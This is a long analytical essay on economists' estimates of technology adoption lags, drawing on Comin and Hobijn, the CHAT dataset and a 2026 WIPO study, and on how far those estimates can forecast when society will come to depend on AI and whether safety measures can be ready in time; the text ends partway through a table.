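# Historical technology adoption lags as evidence for how fast society comes to depend on AI

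## The question and the terms it needs

Diffusion is the spread of a technology across people, firms and countries over time. Economists have studied it formally since the 1950s, and in the last twenty years they have assembled records that let them compare technologies as different as the steamship, the tractor and the 4G phone network. Much of this work concerns the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates the lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The average was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags.

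One could argue from a figure of 45 years that if past technologies took decades to become indispensable, society may have decades to make artificial intelligence safe before relying on it. Governments would then have time to write rules, engineers to build tests and monitoring, and hospitals to plan how to keep working if an AI system failed. Reliance matters most in public institutions and in critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure endangers a society, such as power, water, finance, health care and communications.

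A pessimist could also use adoption lags to draw the opposite conclusion, that no time is left. According to WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a 2026 chapter from the UN's intellectual property agency, people in nearly every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. By that measure, the adoption lag of AI chatbots is close to zero.

First use of a technology, wide use, deep use and dependence are different stages, and decades can separate them. Both arguments treat a technology's arrival as if it were dependence.

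### From invention to dependence

Electricity clearly shows how far apart these events can be, because it has been through all of them. It is also a standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions.

Even the date of electricity's invention is partly a choice. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, uses 1882, when Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station in New York became the first commercial central power station in the United States. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Use of electricity* describes an earlier sale, in 1879, when a San Francisco company sold enough current to run 21 arc lamps. A three-year difference hardly matters when the lag is half a century, but it would matter a great deal for a technology that spreads worldwide in five years.

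Some countries first used electricity early, while others took generations. By the end of 1883, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, Edison had licensed power plants in Milan, Amsterdam, Brussels and St. Petersburg. Across the 73 countries for which Fink and colleagues have usable estimates, the average adoption lag for electricity is 49 years, and in a tenth of them it is 71 years or more.

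Spread among users is a separate process, and it was slow even in the country that had the technology first. After a month of operation, Pearl Street had 59 customers with about 400 lamps in total. By 1884 it had more than 500 customers. In 1940, 58 years after Pearl Street opened, the census first asked Americans how they lit their homes. The U.S. Census Bureau reports that 78.7 per cent of occupied homes had electric light.

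Electricity use per person then kept growing long after the number of users had stopped growing quickly. Total American consumption reached 4.20 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 14 times the 1950 level according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, while the population a little more than doubled. The average household now uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year. The agency's *Energy use in homes* counts well over 100 household uses that electricity can power, whereas Pearl Street's first customers used it almost entirely for lighting.

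Dependence on a technology means that losing it would do serious harm before anyone could put a substitute in place. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Living without electricity* (2016) describes what happened when Lancaster, a city in north-west England, lost its power. On the night of 5 December 2015, operators switched off the city's main substation because a flood threatened it. Some 61,000 properties lost power, and much of the city had no supply for about 30 hours. Most mobile phone coverage went within the hour, since the base stations run on mains electricity and their batteries, where they have any, last an hour or two. Internet connections, card payments and most cash machines stopped. Homes with gas heating went cold because the pumps and controls are electric. Filling stations could not pump petrol. Head teachers closed their schools because they could not heat or light the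 buildings or reach parents by text message.

Engineers brought in 75 large diesel generators as a substitute, some from as far away as Northern Ireland, and used them to reconnect 22,000 customers during the Sunday. The other customers had to wait, and the harm came before the substitute reached them. Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in the foreword that these dependencies "were not difficult to see" but that few people had thought them through.

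In January 1890 a fire nearly destroyed New York's Pearl Street Station, and workers took 11 days to restore service, several times as long as Lancaster waited. But gas lighting was still common, so New Yorkers who lost power could probably go back to it with little more than annoyance. The White House, which got electricity in 1891, kept gas fixtures alongside the new lamps until 1902.

Cities came to depend on electricity at some time between the two failures, but no record gives the year, and Lancaster's history suggests why it would be hard to find. The city's corporation took over a power station in 1922 to supply the town, and most houses would have had a connection by the 1950s. Yet much of what failed in 2015 was newer than that. Landline telephones kept working over most of the city because batteries in the exchange power them, but people who had replaced their old handsets with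 cordless ones could not make a call. Those households had come to depend on electricity for one more thing, as had the shops that took cards and the schools that sent text messages to parents. Dependence of this kind can grow for decades after adoption is complete, so finding out whether a city or an institution has become dependent takes separate tests, not just adoption figures.

### Two ways a technology can spread

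Economists separate the number of users from the amount of use. The extensive margin is how many potential users have the technology at all. The intensive margin, or intensity of use, is how much of it they use once they have adopted it. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, explain the difference with payment cards. The number of card transactions per person in a country is a product of two quantities:

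transactions per person = (share of people who have a card) × (transactions per cardholder)

Suppose half the population has a card and each cardholder uses it twice a month. That averages one transaction per person per month. If the same cardholders later use their cards twenty times a month, the average rises tenfold, but a survey of card ownership would show no change.

Most surveys of new technology ask about ownership rather than extent of use because ownership is easier to ask about. Comin and Mestieri point out that traditional studies count a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. WIPO similarly notes that adoption by 50 per cent of firms is a poor guide to a technology's economic importance if most of them use it only a little. Adoption figures also don't distinguish a firm that could drop a tool tomorrow from one that could not operate without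 it.

Two countries that have both had a technology for a long time can also be decades apart in how intensively they use it. Economists measure this gap with the usage lag, which is how many years ago a leading country, usually the United States, used the technology as much as another country does now. In 1990 Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States did in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. The usage lag differs from the adoption lag, though the two are easy to confuse because both are measured in years.

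### The S-shaped curve

A diffusion curve is a plot of a technology's use over time. The classic one comes from a study of seed. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, examined how American farmers took up hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing specially inbred parent lines and which yielded some 15 to 20 per cent more than the older varieties. Griliches took the percentage of corn acreage under hybrid seed, by state and by year, and fitted a logistic curve to the figures for 31 states:

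P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P is the share of acreage under hybrid seed in year t, K is the ceiling at which the share settles, b sets the speed, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. The curve is S-shaped because the share grows at a rate proportional to both the share already reached and the distance left to the ceiling. Growth is therefore slow at first, when few farmers have switched, fastest halfway to the ceiling, and slow again near it, when few are left to switch.

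Griliches could then reduce the differences between regions to three numbers: an origin, a slope and a ceiling. Because the fitted curve never reaches zero, Griliches defined the origin as the date at which a region reached 10 per cent of its ceiling, which was about 1936 for Iowa and about 1948 for Alabama. With a slope of 1.02, Iowa went from 12 to 88 per cent of its ceiling in about four years, while Alabama, with a slope of 0.51, took about eight. Iowa's ceiling was all of its corn acreage and Alabama's was 80 per cent of it.

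Hybrid corn started late in the South partly because farmers there had to wait for suitable seed. Griliches (1960) explains in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that a hybrid suits a particular growing season, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Once the seed was on sale, farmers switched faster where switching was more profitable. A single adoption date therefore combines two separate delays, the wait for a usable version of a technology and the time people take to decide whether to adopt it.

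A technology that spreads slowly at first can still spread quickly later, as hybrid corn did in Iowa. Geneticists proposed the method behind it in 1908 and found a practical way to produce the seed in 1918. Hybrids covered only 6 per cent of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 but 90 per cent by 1940. An observer in 1934 who expected the previous fifteen or so years of almost no adoption to continue for another fifteen would have been badly wrong.

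Adoption on the farms also had both margins. Almost no farmer planted all of his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, so the proportion of Iowa farmers who had tried hybrids exceeded the proportion of land planted with them.

Two limits of the S-curve matter for forecasting. First, it describes a path without explaining it. Griliches later wrote that time was "essentially exogenous" in the formula and that he had not been entirely happy with this. The share rises with time alone, and the equation includes no price or profit. Second, the curve needs a ceiling. Acreage has one, since a farmer cannot plant more than all of his land, but kilowatt-hours per person have no obvious maximum. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies stop following a logistic path once the measure includes intensity of use. Comin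 and Mestieri report a test on 3,921 technology-country pairs from an early version of the CHAT (Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology) dataset, in which the logistic curve fit poorly in 53 per cent of cases. Fitting an S-curve to the share of firms that use AI may therefore show when that share will level off, but not how much work those firms will hand over to AI afterwards.

### The inference in five premises

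The argument from history is used to estimate the lead time for safety, which is the number of years by which a safety measure precedes dependence on the technology. If hospitals come to depend on an AI system in 2040 and a reliable way of checking its output takes effect in 2035, the lead time is five years. If the check doesn't take effect until 2045, the lead time is minus five years, and during those years hospitals depend on a system that nobody can properly check.

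Estimating that lead time from historical adoption lags requires five premises. If any of them is false, dependence could come sooner than the lags suggest, or much later.

1. Economists can measure how long past technologies took to arrive. This fails if the answer depends mainly on which year they pick for the invention, or on which countries happened to keep records.

2. The lags follow a trend that will hold for new technologies. It will not hold if the lags have shortened only because the recent technologies in the data, such as mobile networks, are of a kind that spreads fast.

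3. AI belongs to the same reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster draws a prediction about a new one. The premise is false if AI spreads by a different route from most of those technologies, for instance through phones and computers that people already own.

4. The date of adoption tells us when dependence will come. This breaks down if the interval between the two varies so much from one technology to another that knowing the first date barely narrows down the second.

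5. Safety measures can be ready within that interval. They cannot be if they take longer to develop than dependence takes to form, or if their designers need evidence that only widespread use can produce.

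## How adoption lags are measured

To calculate the average lag of 45 years, Comin and Hobijn used a mathematical model to infer adoption dates from the growth in each technology's use, rather than looking up when each country got its first steamship or telephone. "Adoption" therefore has a technical meaning in their results, and some of their dates would surprise a historian.

### What the data count

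The estimates are based on the CHAT dataset, which covers 104 technologies in 161 countries (Comin and Hobijn, 2009, *The CHAT Dataset*). Some series begin in the early nineteenth century, and the data end in 2003. Most entries are national totals, such as the tonnage of ships in use, the kilowatt-hours of electricity generated, the distance passengers travelled by rail, and the number of lines on the public telephone network. A few entries count users instead, such as households that subscribe to cable television.

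Totals are easier to obtain than adoption rates. To draw a curve like the one Griliches drew for hybrid corn, an economist must know how many farmers or firms could adopt a technology and how many have. That takes surveys, which exist for few technologies in few countries, whereas governments and trade associations have counted ships and telegrams for generations. But a total doesn't separate how many people or firms use a technology (the extensive margin) from how much each one uses it (the intensive margin).

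The data cover some countries and periods better than others. Medical technologies make up 44 of the 104 technologies, and nearly all of their figures come from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. As a result, the series for MRI scanners are long enough to analyse in only 12 countries. Counts of cotton spindles come from a trade bulletin whose listed volumes run from 1922 to 1954, although economists who use the counts date the invention to 1779. Borders also changed, and Comin and Hobijn treat Russia and the Soviet Union as one country but Czechoslovakia and its successors as different ones. Definitions changed too. Danish ship counts leave out ferries and fishing boats until 1831, so Comin and Hobijn rescaled the earlier figures to match the later ones.

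CHAT covers several kinds of critical infrastructure, including power, telephones, card payments and hospital equipment, but not ministries, courts or local councils. Lags estimated from it therefore cannot show how quickly public administration adopted any technology. Forecasters would particularly like to know how quickly public administration will adopt AI.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, by Comin and Hobijn, covers 15 technologies, including steam and motor ships, railways, cars, aircraft, the telegraph, electricity, personal computers and the internet. Across 166 countries, that makes 2,490 possible country-technology pairs. Comin and Hobijn required more than ten annual observations for each pair, which excluded almost half of them and left 1,278 for estimation.

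### From a growth curve to a date

Comin and Hobijn model a technology as a growing collection of production methods, which they call vintages. New vintages of the tractor, for example, keep appearing, each more productive than the last. A country trails the world's best vintage by a fixed number of years, its adoption lag. If its lag for tractors is 30 years, its farmers in 1960 use every vintage that existed by 1930 but no later ones. The lag is therefore both the delay before the first version arrives and the number of years by which the best version in use trails the world's best.

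A country's productivity with the technology then grows for two reasons. Newer vintages are better, which raises productivity at a steady rate. A wider range of vintages also helps, just as a workshop gets more done with many specialised tools than with one. The gain from variety is large at first and then fades. The range of vintages a country can use doubles in its second year but grows by only 2 per cent in its fifty-first.

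Higher productivity makes whatever the technology produces cheaper, so people buy more of it. Use therefore rises steeply just after the technology arrives and settles later into slower, steadier growth. Comin and Hobijn simplify the model to an equation that they can fit to data:

m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − T) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + ε

Here m is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year t, such as tonnage or kilowatt-hours, and T is the adoption year the economists want to find. The logarithms of GDP and population are y and l, so y − l is the logarithm of income per person. The equation includes income because richer countries buy more of everything and pay higher wages, which raise the cost of production. β₁ sets the level of use in that country, β₂ is a steady trend, β₃ is a multiplier, and ε is the error. The other two values come from earlier research. μ is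 1.3, based on estimates of how far manufacturers price above cost, and α is 0.3, based on the share of income that does not go to wages.

Once income is accounted for, only the term ln(t − T) makes the curve bend. Its slope depends on t − T, the number of years since adoption. If, for illustration, the multipliers in front of the term come to 1, it adds about 20 per cent to use each year when the country is five years past adoption, 5 per cent at 20 years, and 1 per cent after a century. So if an economist removes the effects of income and trend and finds that use is still growing by 5 per cent a year, the country must have adopted the technology about 20 years before. The actual estimation applies the same logic to the whole series instead of a single year.

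The adoption dates of old technologies are hard to estimate. This term adds 1 per cent a year to growth in a country 100 years past adoption and 0.83 per cent in a country 120 years past adoption, so an error of a sixth of a percentage point in measured growth would move the estimated adoption date by two decades.

In the model, the trend β₂ and the multiplier β₃ depend on the technology and not on the country, so they should be the same everywhere. Comin and Hobijn therefore estimate them once, from American data, together with the American adoption year. They then fit each other country separately, keeping the American values of β₂ and β₃ and finding the level β₁ and adoption year T that best match its data. They start with the United States because they judge its data to be the most reliable, and because they expect a model that assumes well-functioning markets to fit the United States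 better than countries with heavily distorted markets.

To test the procedure, they used the model to generate artificial data on computers, with adoption lags they had chosen, and then tried to recover those lags. The estimates were off by an average of 0.04 years, or about two weeks. This is good evidence that the procedure can recover an adoption date when the model is true, but it doesn't show whether real countries behave like the model.

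### Steamships in four countries

The working paper's main example is steam and motor shipping. Comin and Hobijn date the invention to 1788, the year of the first American patent for a steamboat design, and measure use by the tonnage of merchant ships.

American tonnage was already growing slowly relative to income in the early part of the record. In the model, a curve that is flat so early means the United States had adopted long before, and its estimated adoption date is 1813, a lag of 25 years. Argentina's curve is steeper in most years, which gives an estimate of 1868, and Japan's is steeper still, which gives 1901. Nigeria's estimate is 1959, a lag of 171 years.

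Japan had more steam tonnage than Argentina relative to the size of its economy, yet its estimated adoption date is 33 years later. By design, β₁ captures a high level of use, which has no effect on T, so a country can adopt late and then use the technology heavily. This lets economists study how intensively countries use a technology separately from when it arrived.

The model fits Japan poorly, explaining only 14 per cent of the variation in tonnage over time, compared with 85 per cent in Nigeria and 95 or 96 per cent in Argentina and the United States. The Second World War destroyed almost all of the Japanese merchant fleet, and the country had to rebuild it. The equation has no term for a war, so the estimate of 1901 comes from fitting a smooth curve across the loss and the rebuilding.

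### The estimates

Comin and Hobijn apply two tests to their 1,278 estimates. They call an estimate implausible if it puts adoption more than ten years before the technology's invention, a margin that allows for error. They call it imprecise if its standard error exceeds the square root of the number of years between the invention and 2003. For electricity, that limit is 11 years. The tests leave 836 usable estimates and exclude 397 as implausible and 45 as imprecise.

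They name three causes of implausible results. In some countries, the data are too noisy to show the bend in the adoption curve. In others, including some African countries after decolonisation or civil war, use of the technology grew faster over time, whereas the model predicts slowing growth. In others still, the records begin so long after adoption that the curve is already nearly straight.

The 836 usable estimates average 47 years in the October 2008 working paper, and the average in the published article is 45 years. The working paper's estimates vary widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Their median is only 35 years, and a few very long lags, mostly for ships and railways, raise the average.

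Comin and Hobijn also found that the technology accounts for 54 per cent of the variance in adoption lags and the country for 18 per cent. Another 11 per cent is shared between the two, because the sample covers different countries for different technologies, and 17 per cent is unexplained. Knowing the technology therefore helps a forecaster much more than knowing the country, and an average over all technologies is a weak guide to any new one.

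Later studies have enlarged the sample, but the average has changed little. Comin and Mestieri's handbook chapter used 25 technologies and found a mean lag of 44 years. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) refined the method and found 42 years. In a 2026 study for WIPO, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network, and found 41 years. All of these studies draw on CHAT and use versions of the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measurements would be.

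The table shows some of WIPO's estimates. The fourth column leaves out the fastest and slowest tenth of countries. The last column compares the number of usable estimates with the number of countries that had data.

| Technology | Invention year | Mean lag (years) | Lag in the middle 80% of countries | Usable estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 | 35 to 171 | 25 of 34 |
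| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 32 to 180 | 38 of 63 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 | 37 to 120 | 32 of 80 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 1 to 92 | 49 of 139 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 to 71 | 73 of 118 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 | 60 of 121 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 to 65 | 35 of 62 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 36 to 38 | 21 of 26 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 | 63 of 64 |
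| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 | 43 of 45 |
| 2G networks | 1991 | 8 | 4 to 11 | 23 of 110 |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 7 | 2 to 10 | 43 of 87 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 | 32 of 54 |
| All 31 technologies | | 41 | 7 to 81 | 1,275 of 2,233 |

The lags tend to shorten for later inventions, with solar power and electric cars as conspicuous exceptions.

Two statements in WIPO's text conflict with its table. The text gives spindles, at 117 years, as the longest lag, but the table lists ships at 119. The second discrepancy matters more for forecasts about AI. The abstract puts the average lag for technologies invented after 2000 at 15 years, but the table has only two such technologies, 3G and 4G, with lags of 7 and 2 years. The 13 technologies in the full table that date from 1950 or later average about 17 years, so the 15 may describe that longer period. A forecaster who applied the 15-year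 average to the newest technologies would assume a lag at least twice as long as the table's estimate for either 3G or 4G.

### How far to trust a date

Two patterns in the results support the method. Comin and Hobijn do not require related technologies to have similar lags, yet they estimate similar ones for cars (46 years) and trucks (40 years). Their estimates also fit what historians know of East Asia. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than the average country, and often later than countries in sub-Saharan Africa. They adopted the newer ones about as fast as rich countries, and their output per person grew by around 6 per cent a year between 1960 and 1995.

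However, the estimated adoption date for a single country and technology can be badly wrong. The working paper dates the invention of passenger railways to 1825, when the first regular service for goods and passengers began in the north of England. Yet Britain's estimated lag is 106 years, 5 years longer than the average, which puts British adoption at around 1931. The likely reason is missing data. Comin and Mestieri note that British railway records lack the early phase of diffusion, and they use Germany instead of Britain in their own work.

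The working paper's average lag for electricity is 57 years, and the American lag is 37 years shorter, which puts American adoption around 1902. That cannot be the date of first use, because Comin and Hobijn date the invention from Pearl Street Station in New York, which was selling current 20 years earlier. T is better read as the starting year that makes the model's curve fit the whole record of a country's use. Comin and Hobijn describe the American date for steamships this way, as the year with which the pattern of use is consistent on average.

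The plausibility test did not catch the British railway date because it rejects dates that are too early but has no limit for dates that are too late. If errors fall on both sides, removing only the early ones makes the average lag too long.

Missing data can push the average the other way. Comin and Hobijn point out that records for older technologies are scarcest in poor countries, which tended to adopt them slowly. The slowest adoptions are therefore the most likely to be missing, so the estimated lags for poor countries are probably too short. Nobody has worked out which error is larger.

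Excluding poor data can bias the average lag, and the problem is worst where the most data are excluded. Only 57 per cent of WIPO's country-technology pairs pass its quality tests, and for 2G networks only 23 of 110 countries do. The 2G data begin in 2000, nine years after the first network opened in Finland, so they probably miss the period of fastest adoption in many countries. The 23 remaining countries may well be late adopters, in which case the 8-year average for 2G is too long.

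WIPO's precision test could have a similar effect on short lags. An estimate passes if it is statistically significant, meaning roughly that it is at least twice its standard error. If the test applies to the lag itself, as it does in the handbook chapter by Comin and Mestieri, a 40-year lag passes with a standard error of 20 years, but a 2-year lag needs a standard error of 1 year or less. Very fast adoptions, the cases most relevant to AI, would be the hardest to keep in the sample.

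#### Shared parameters and constant lags

The American values of β₂ and β₃ do not suit every country. Americans sent fewer telegrams and made fewer train journeys in the later part of the record, so the trend estimated from American data slopes down and fits badly where people kept using telegrams and trains. In about 7 per cent of the usable cases, the fitted curve fits worse than a flat line at the country's average, and more than half of these cases are telegraphs or passenger railways.

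Later work eased the assumption. Comin and Mestieri estimated the shared values from the United States, Britain and France together, except where one of the three lacked early data. They also let the curvature β₃ differ from country to country. In 94 per cent of pairs they could not reject the hypothesis that it equalled the shared value, compared with 69 per cent in an earlier test on the 15 original technologies. The lags from the two approaches had a correlation of 0.93. Because noisy data make any hypothesis hard to reject, this correlation is stronger evidence that the ranking of countries and technologies hardly depends on which country's curve the economists use.

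The assumption that a country's lag for a technology never changes is harder to test. A country might start 50 years behind and then catch up until its factories have the latest equipment. The model doesn't allow for this, and Comin and Hobijn say that the data vary too little to estimate a changing lag. When the lag does change, their estimate tends to be closer to its value at the time of adoption. The estimate may therefore be a fair guide to when a technology arrived but a poor one to how modern the country's version is decades later.

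#### The choice of invention year

The choice of invention year hardly affects the lag for electricity, but it can change the lag for recent technologies greatly. Comin and Hobijn date the internet to 1983, when its present communication protocol came into use. Counting from 1969, when computers first exchanged messages over its predecessor, the ARPANET, would lengthen WIPO's average lag for the internet from 6 years to 20.

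WIPO dates electric cars to 1973, when General Motors built a prototype for city driving, but electric cars were already on American streets around 1900. Their adoption lag could be 37 years or more than a century, depending on the starting date. For AI, a forecaster could measure from the first neural networks in the 1950s or from ChatGPT in 2022, and the two lags would differ by more than 60 years.

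The newest technologies also have very short records. In four of the six cases that WIPO added, the average estimated adoption year falls within a year of the start of the data. Both are 2010 for electric cars. The adoption year and the first year of data are 1999 and 2000 for 2G, 2008 and 2007 for 3G, and 2011 and 2012 for 4G. Agencies may begin to count a technology when it takes off, but it is still hard to tell from these series whether the estimates reflect when the technology arrived or when data collection began.

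The mobile network figures also differ from the older series because they count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The 2-year lag for 4G is therefore mainly the time operators took to build masts, while the 49-year lag for electricity is based on how much power countries generated. The AI equivalent of 4G coverage would be the share of people who could open a chatbot if they wanted to.

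#### First use and estimated adoption

Records of first use, such as Edison's European licences of 1883, give far shorter lags than the model does. Judged by the first power plant, electricity reached parts of Europe almost at once. The working paper's average lag for electricity in 15 rich countries other than the United States, Britain and Japan is 32 years, which puts adoption around 1914. The model's date is later because it depends on how electricity use grew over the following century.

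ChatGPT reached nearly every country within days, but that measures first use, so it should be compared with Edison's plants and not with the 45-year average lag, which is estimated from the amount of use. Nobody can yet calculate that second kind of lag for chatbots, because Comin and Hobijn's method requires more than ten annual observations of the amount of use in a country, and a series that began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 will not have them until 2032.

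## What the trend in adoption lags predicts for AI

Countries have tended to adopt newer technologies sooner after their invention than older ones. WIPO measures the trend by regressing the logarithm of each country's estimated lag on the technology's year of invention. Across all 31 technologies, the fitted line is:

ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (invention year − 1820)

On this trend line, the adoption lag is about 1.1 per cent shorter for each year later a technology appears. It halves every 62 years, so a technology from 1920 has about a third the lag of one from 1820.

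If we treat ChatGPT's release in 2022 as the invention, the year term is 202, ln(lag) is 4.350 − 2.242 = 2.108, and the lag is e^2.108, or about 8 years. The typical country would then adopt generative AI in about 2030, where "adopt" has the model's technical sense and does not mean first use.

### Seven fits, seven forecasts

WIPO also fits the line separately for advanced and developing economies, and for technologies invented before and after 1990. For a technology invented in 2022, the fits give lags of 1 to 11 years. In the table, x is the invention year minus 1820, and R² is the share of the variation in ln(lag) that the line explains.

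| Sample | ln(lag) | Observations | R² | Lag for 2022 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies, all countries | 4.350 − 0.0111x | 1,237 | 0.47 | 8.2 |
| All technologies, advanced economies | 3.673 − 0.00678x | 330 | 0.20 | 10.0 |
| All technologies, developing economies | 4.538 − 0.0122x | 907 | 0.57 | 8.0 |
| Pre-1990 technologies, all countries | 4.255 − 0.00923x | 1,147 | 0.36 | 10.9 |
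| Post-1990 technologies, all countries | 11.96 − 0.0570x | 90 | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| Post-1990 technologies, advanced economies | 14.09 − 0.0699x | 12 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Post-1990 technologies, developing economies | 11.53 − 0.0544x | 78 | 0.57 | 1.7 |

The second and third rows imply that poor countries would adopt AI two years before rich ones, which is hard to believe. For a technology invented in 1820, the same two formulas give lags of 39 years in advanced economies and 94 in developing ones. Because lags fell faster in developing economies, the two lines meet at an invention date of about 1980 and then cross. Any two straight lines with different slopes cross somewhere, and WIPO's historical estimates show advanced economies consistently adopting first, so the crossing is an artefact of extending the lines too far. The 8-year forecast for all countries comes from the same kind of line, extended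 over the same distance.

The post-1990 fits put the rich countries ahead again, but the fit for advanced economies has only 12 observations. Its slope is barely twice its standard error, so the data are compatible with lags shrinking by 13 per cent a year or hardly at all. WIPO itself advises caution about this result.

### Why the post-1990 forecast is so short

The estimates in the table differ mainly between fits that include older technologies, which give 8 to 11 years, and fits that use only post-1990 ones, which give less than 2. The post-1990 sample is three generations of mobile phone network (2G, 3G and 4G). WIPO weights its regressions so that each technology counts equally, so the post-1990 fit is effectively a line through three points, even though it has 90 observations.

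A line can fit three points well and still be useless for predicting others. The post-1990 line, extended back to 1876, would give the telephone an adoption lag of about 6,400 years. Extending it forward to a chatbot also applies it to a different kind of technology in a period it doesn't cover.

The mobile figures measure coverage, which operators could often extend by adding new equipment to masts that already carried an older generation. A forecast based on these figures therefore estimates how soon AI will become available, and is little guide to how soon people will use it.

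WIPO also starts counting at a later stage of development for the three networks than for some other technologies. It dates each network from its first commercial launch, such as that of 4G in Norway in 2009, but it dates cellphones and electric cars from 1973 prototypes and solar power from a silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954. A lag counted from a prototype includes the years of engineering before anyone could buy the product. If WIPO dated cellphones from 1979, when Japan's telephone company NTT opened the first commercial cellular network, their average lag would fall from 14 years to 8, the same as for 2G.

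The start date of the records may explain even more of the apparent acceleration. The model includes the term ln(t − T), where T is the adoption year, and this term is defined only for years after T. A country's estimated adoption date therefore cannot be later than the first year of its data. The records begin 9 years after launch for 2G, 6 for 3G and 3 for 4G, close to the lags of 9, 5 and 3 years that the post-1990 line gives. Some countries' records start later, which allows longer lags, but the acceleration may largely reflect how soon the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that collects the figures, began to count each generation.

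The logarithm causes a smaller problem in the opposite direction. The regression for all technologies uses only 1,237 of WIPO's 1,275 usable lag estimates, probably because some estimated lags are negative, and zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. At least a tenth of the 4G estimates are −1 year or lower. The missing 38 would be the fastest adoptions in the data. They include 3 of the 15 usable estimates for post-1990 technologies in advanced economies. Leaving them out makes the predicted lags too long, especially for these recent technologies, which most resemble AI in a rich country.

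### When was AI invented?

A forecaster could also count from a date before 2022. The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current wave of research. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. The table applies WIPO's lines to each date. It omits the post-1990 line for 1956 because that date lies far outside the line's range.

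| Starting event | Lag, all technologies | Typical adoption year | Lag, post-1990 technologies | Typical adoption year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 17 years | 1973 | – | – |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 9 years | 2021 | 2.8 years | 2015 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 2026 | 2.1 years | 2019 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 8 years | 2030 | 1.6 years | 2024 |

Moving AI's start date from 1956 to 2022 cuts the predicted adoption lag in half, by about nine years, but postpones the predicted year of adoption by 57 years.

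The forecast for 1956 is wrong, since in 1973 AI was still confined to a few research laboratories. The forecast of 2019 is harder to dismiss. By then Google had moved its translation service to neural networks, and people in most countries could use it on their phones, but almost nobody had talked to a chatbot like today's. Whether 2019 is a good forecast depends on which of these products counts as AI.

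A forecast should at least start from the same kind of event as the dates used to fit the trend line. ChatGPT's release was a public launch, like the launch of 4G in Norway, so the post-1990 line, if it is useful at all, should be applied from that release. The transformer, published in 2017, was a technical demonstration, closer to the Bell Labs solar cell. A forecaster who applies the post-1990 line from 2017 treats a research paper as a product launch and so predicts adoption too early.

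### Did generative AI spread within days?

WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) provides a direct observation instead of an extrapolation. It reports that the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release.

The first figure is an average of lags estimated with the model, and the second is an observation of first use. They look alike because WIPO, in the report's opening chapter, defines the adoption lag as the time until a technology's first recorded adoption in a country. That chapter's estimates exclude generative AI.

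According to WIPO, the United States accounted for more than 70 per cent of global traffic to generative AI services at launch, so many other countries may have had only a few users. The American share fell to about 25 per cent within a month and later settled near 20 per cent. By mid-2023 ChatGPT had roughly 500 million unique users a month. Substantial international spread therefore took months, which is still very fast.

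The observation shows that one of the two delays Griliches found in hybrid corn, the wait for a usable version, has almost disappeared for people who have an internet connection and speak a widely supported language. A count of countries doesn't measure the other delay, the time people take to decide whether to adopt.

Language still creates a delay of the first kind. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, estimated how many people were covered by at least one ready-to-use conversational AI model in each year from 2020 to 2024. They fitted a Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped like the logistic but not symmetrical. Mobile phones, personal computers and electric cars all started slowly, as is usual, but conversational AI's coverage began at about 40 per cent of its ceiling, according to the estimate with the standard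 form of the curve.

Occhini and colleagues attribute the missing slow phase to developers training models in hundreds of languages at once. Coverage therefore jumps when a company releases a model, before any speaker of those languages decides to use it. But more than 90 per cent of the world's living languages have little or no support. Like 4G coverage, this measure shows who could use the technology rather than who does.

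### Which past technologies does AI resemble?

How reliably the trend predicts future adoption depends partly on what caused it. WIPO's chapter describes Christophe Van den Bulte's *New product diffusion acceleration* (2000), a study of 31 electrical appliances that American households adopted between 1923 and 1996. By the 1980s, products went from limited use to near saturation in about half the time it took in mid-century. Van den Bulte attributed the acceleration partly to rising incomes and low unemployment, and partly to the products themselves. Television sets, for example, could spread quickly because broadcasters already had networks or could build them quickly. If lags have shortened mainly because more recent technologies use existing networks, there is no reason to expect a new technology that needs its own network to follow the trend.

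WIPO's estimates fit this explanation fairly well. For each technology, the next table compares the lag from the line for all technologies with WIPO's estimated median lag.

| Technology | Invention year | Lag on the trend line (years) | Median estimated lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954 | 18 | 59 |
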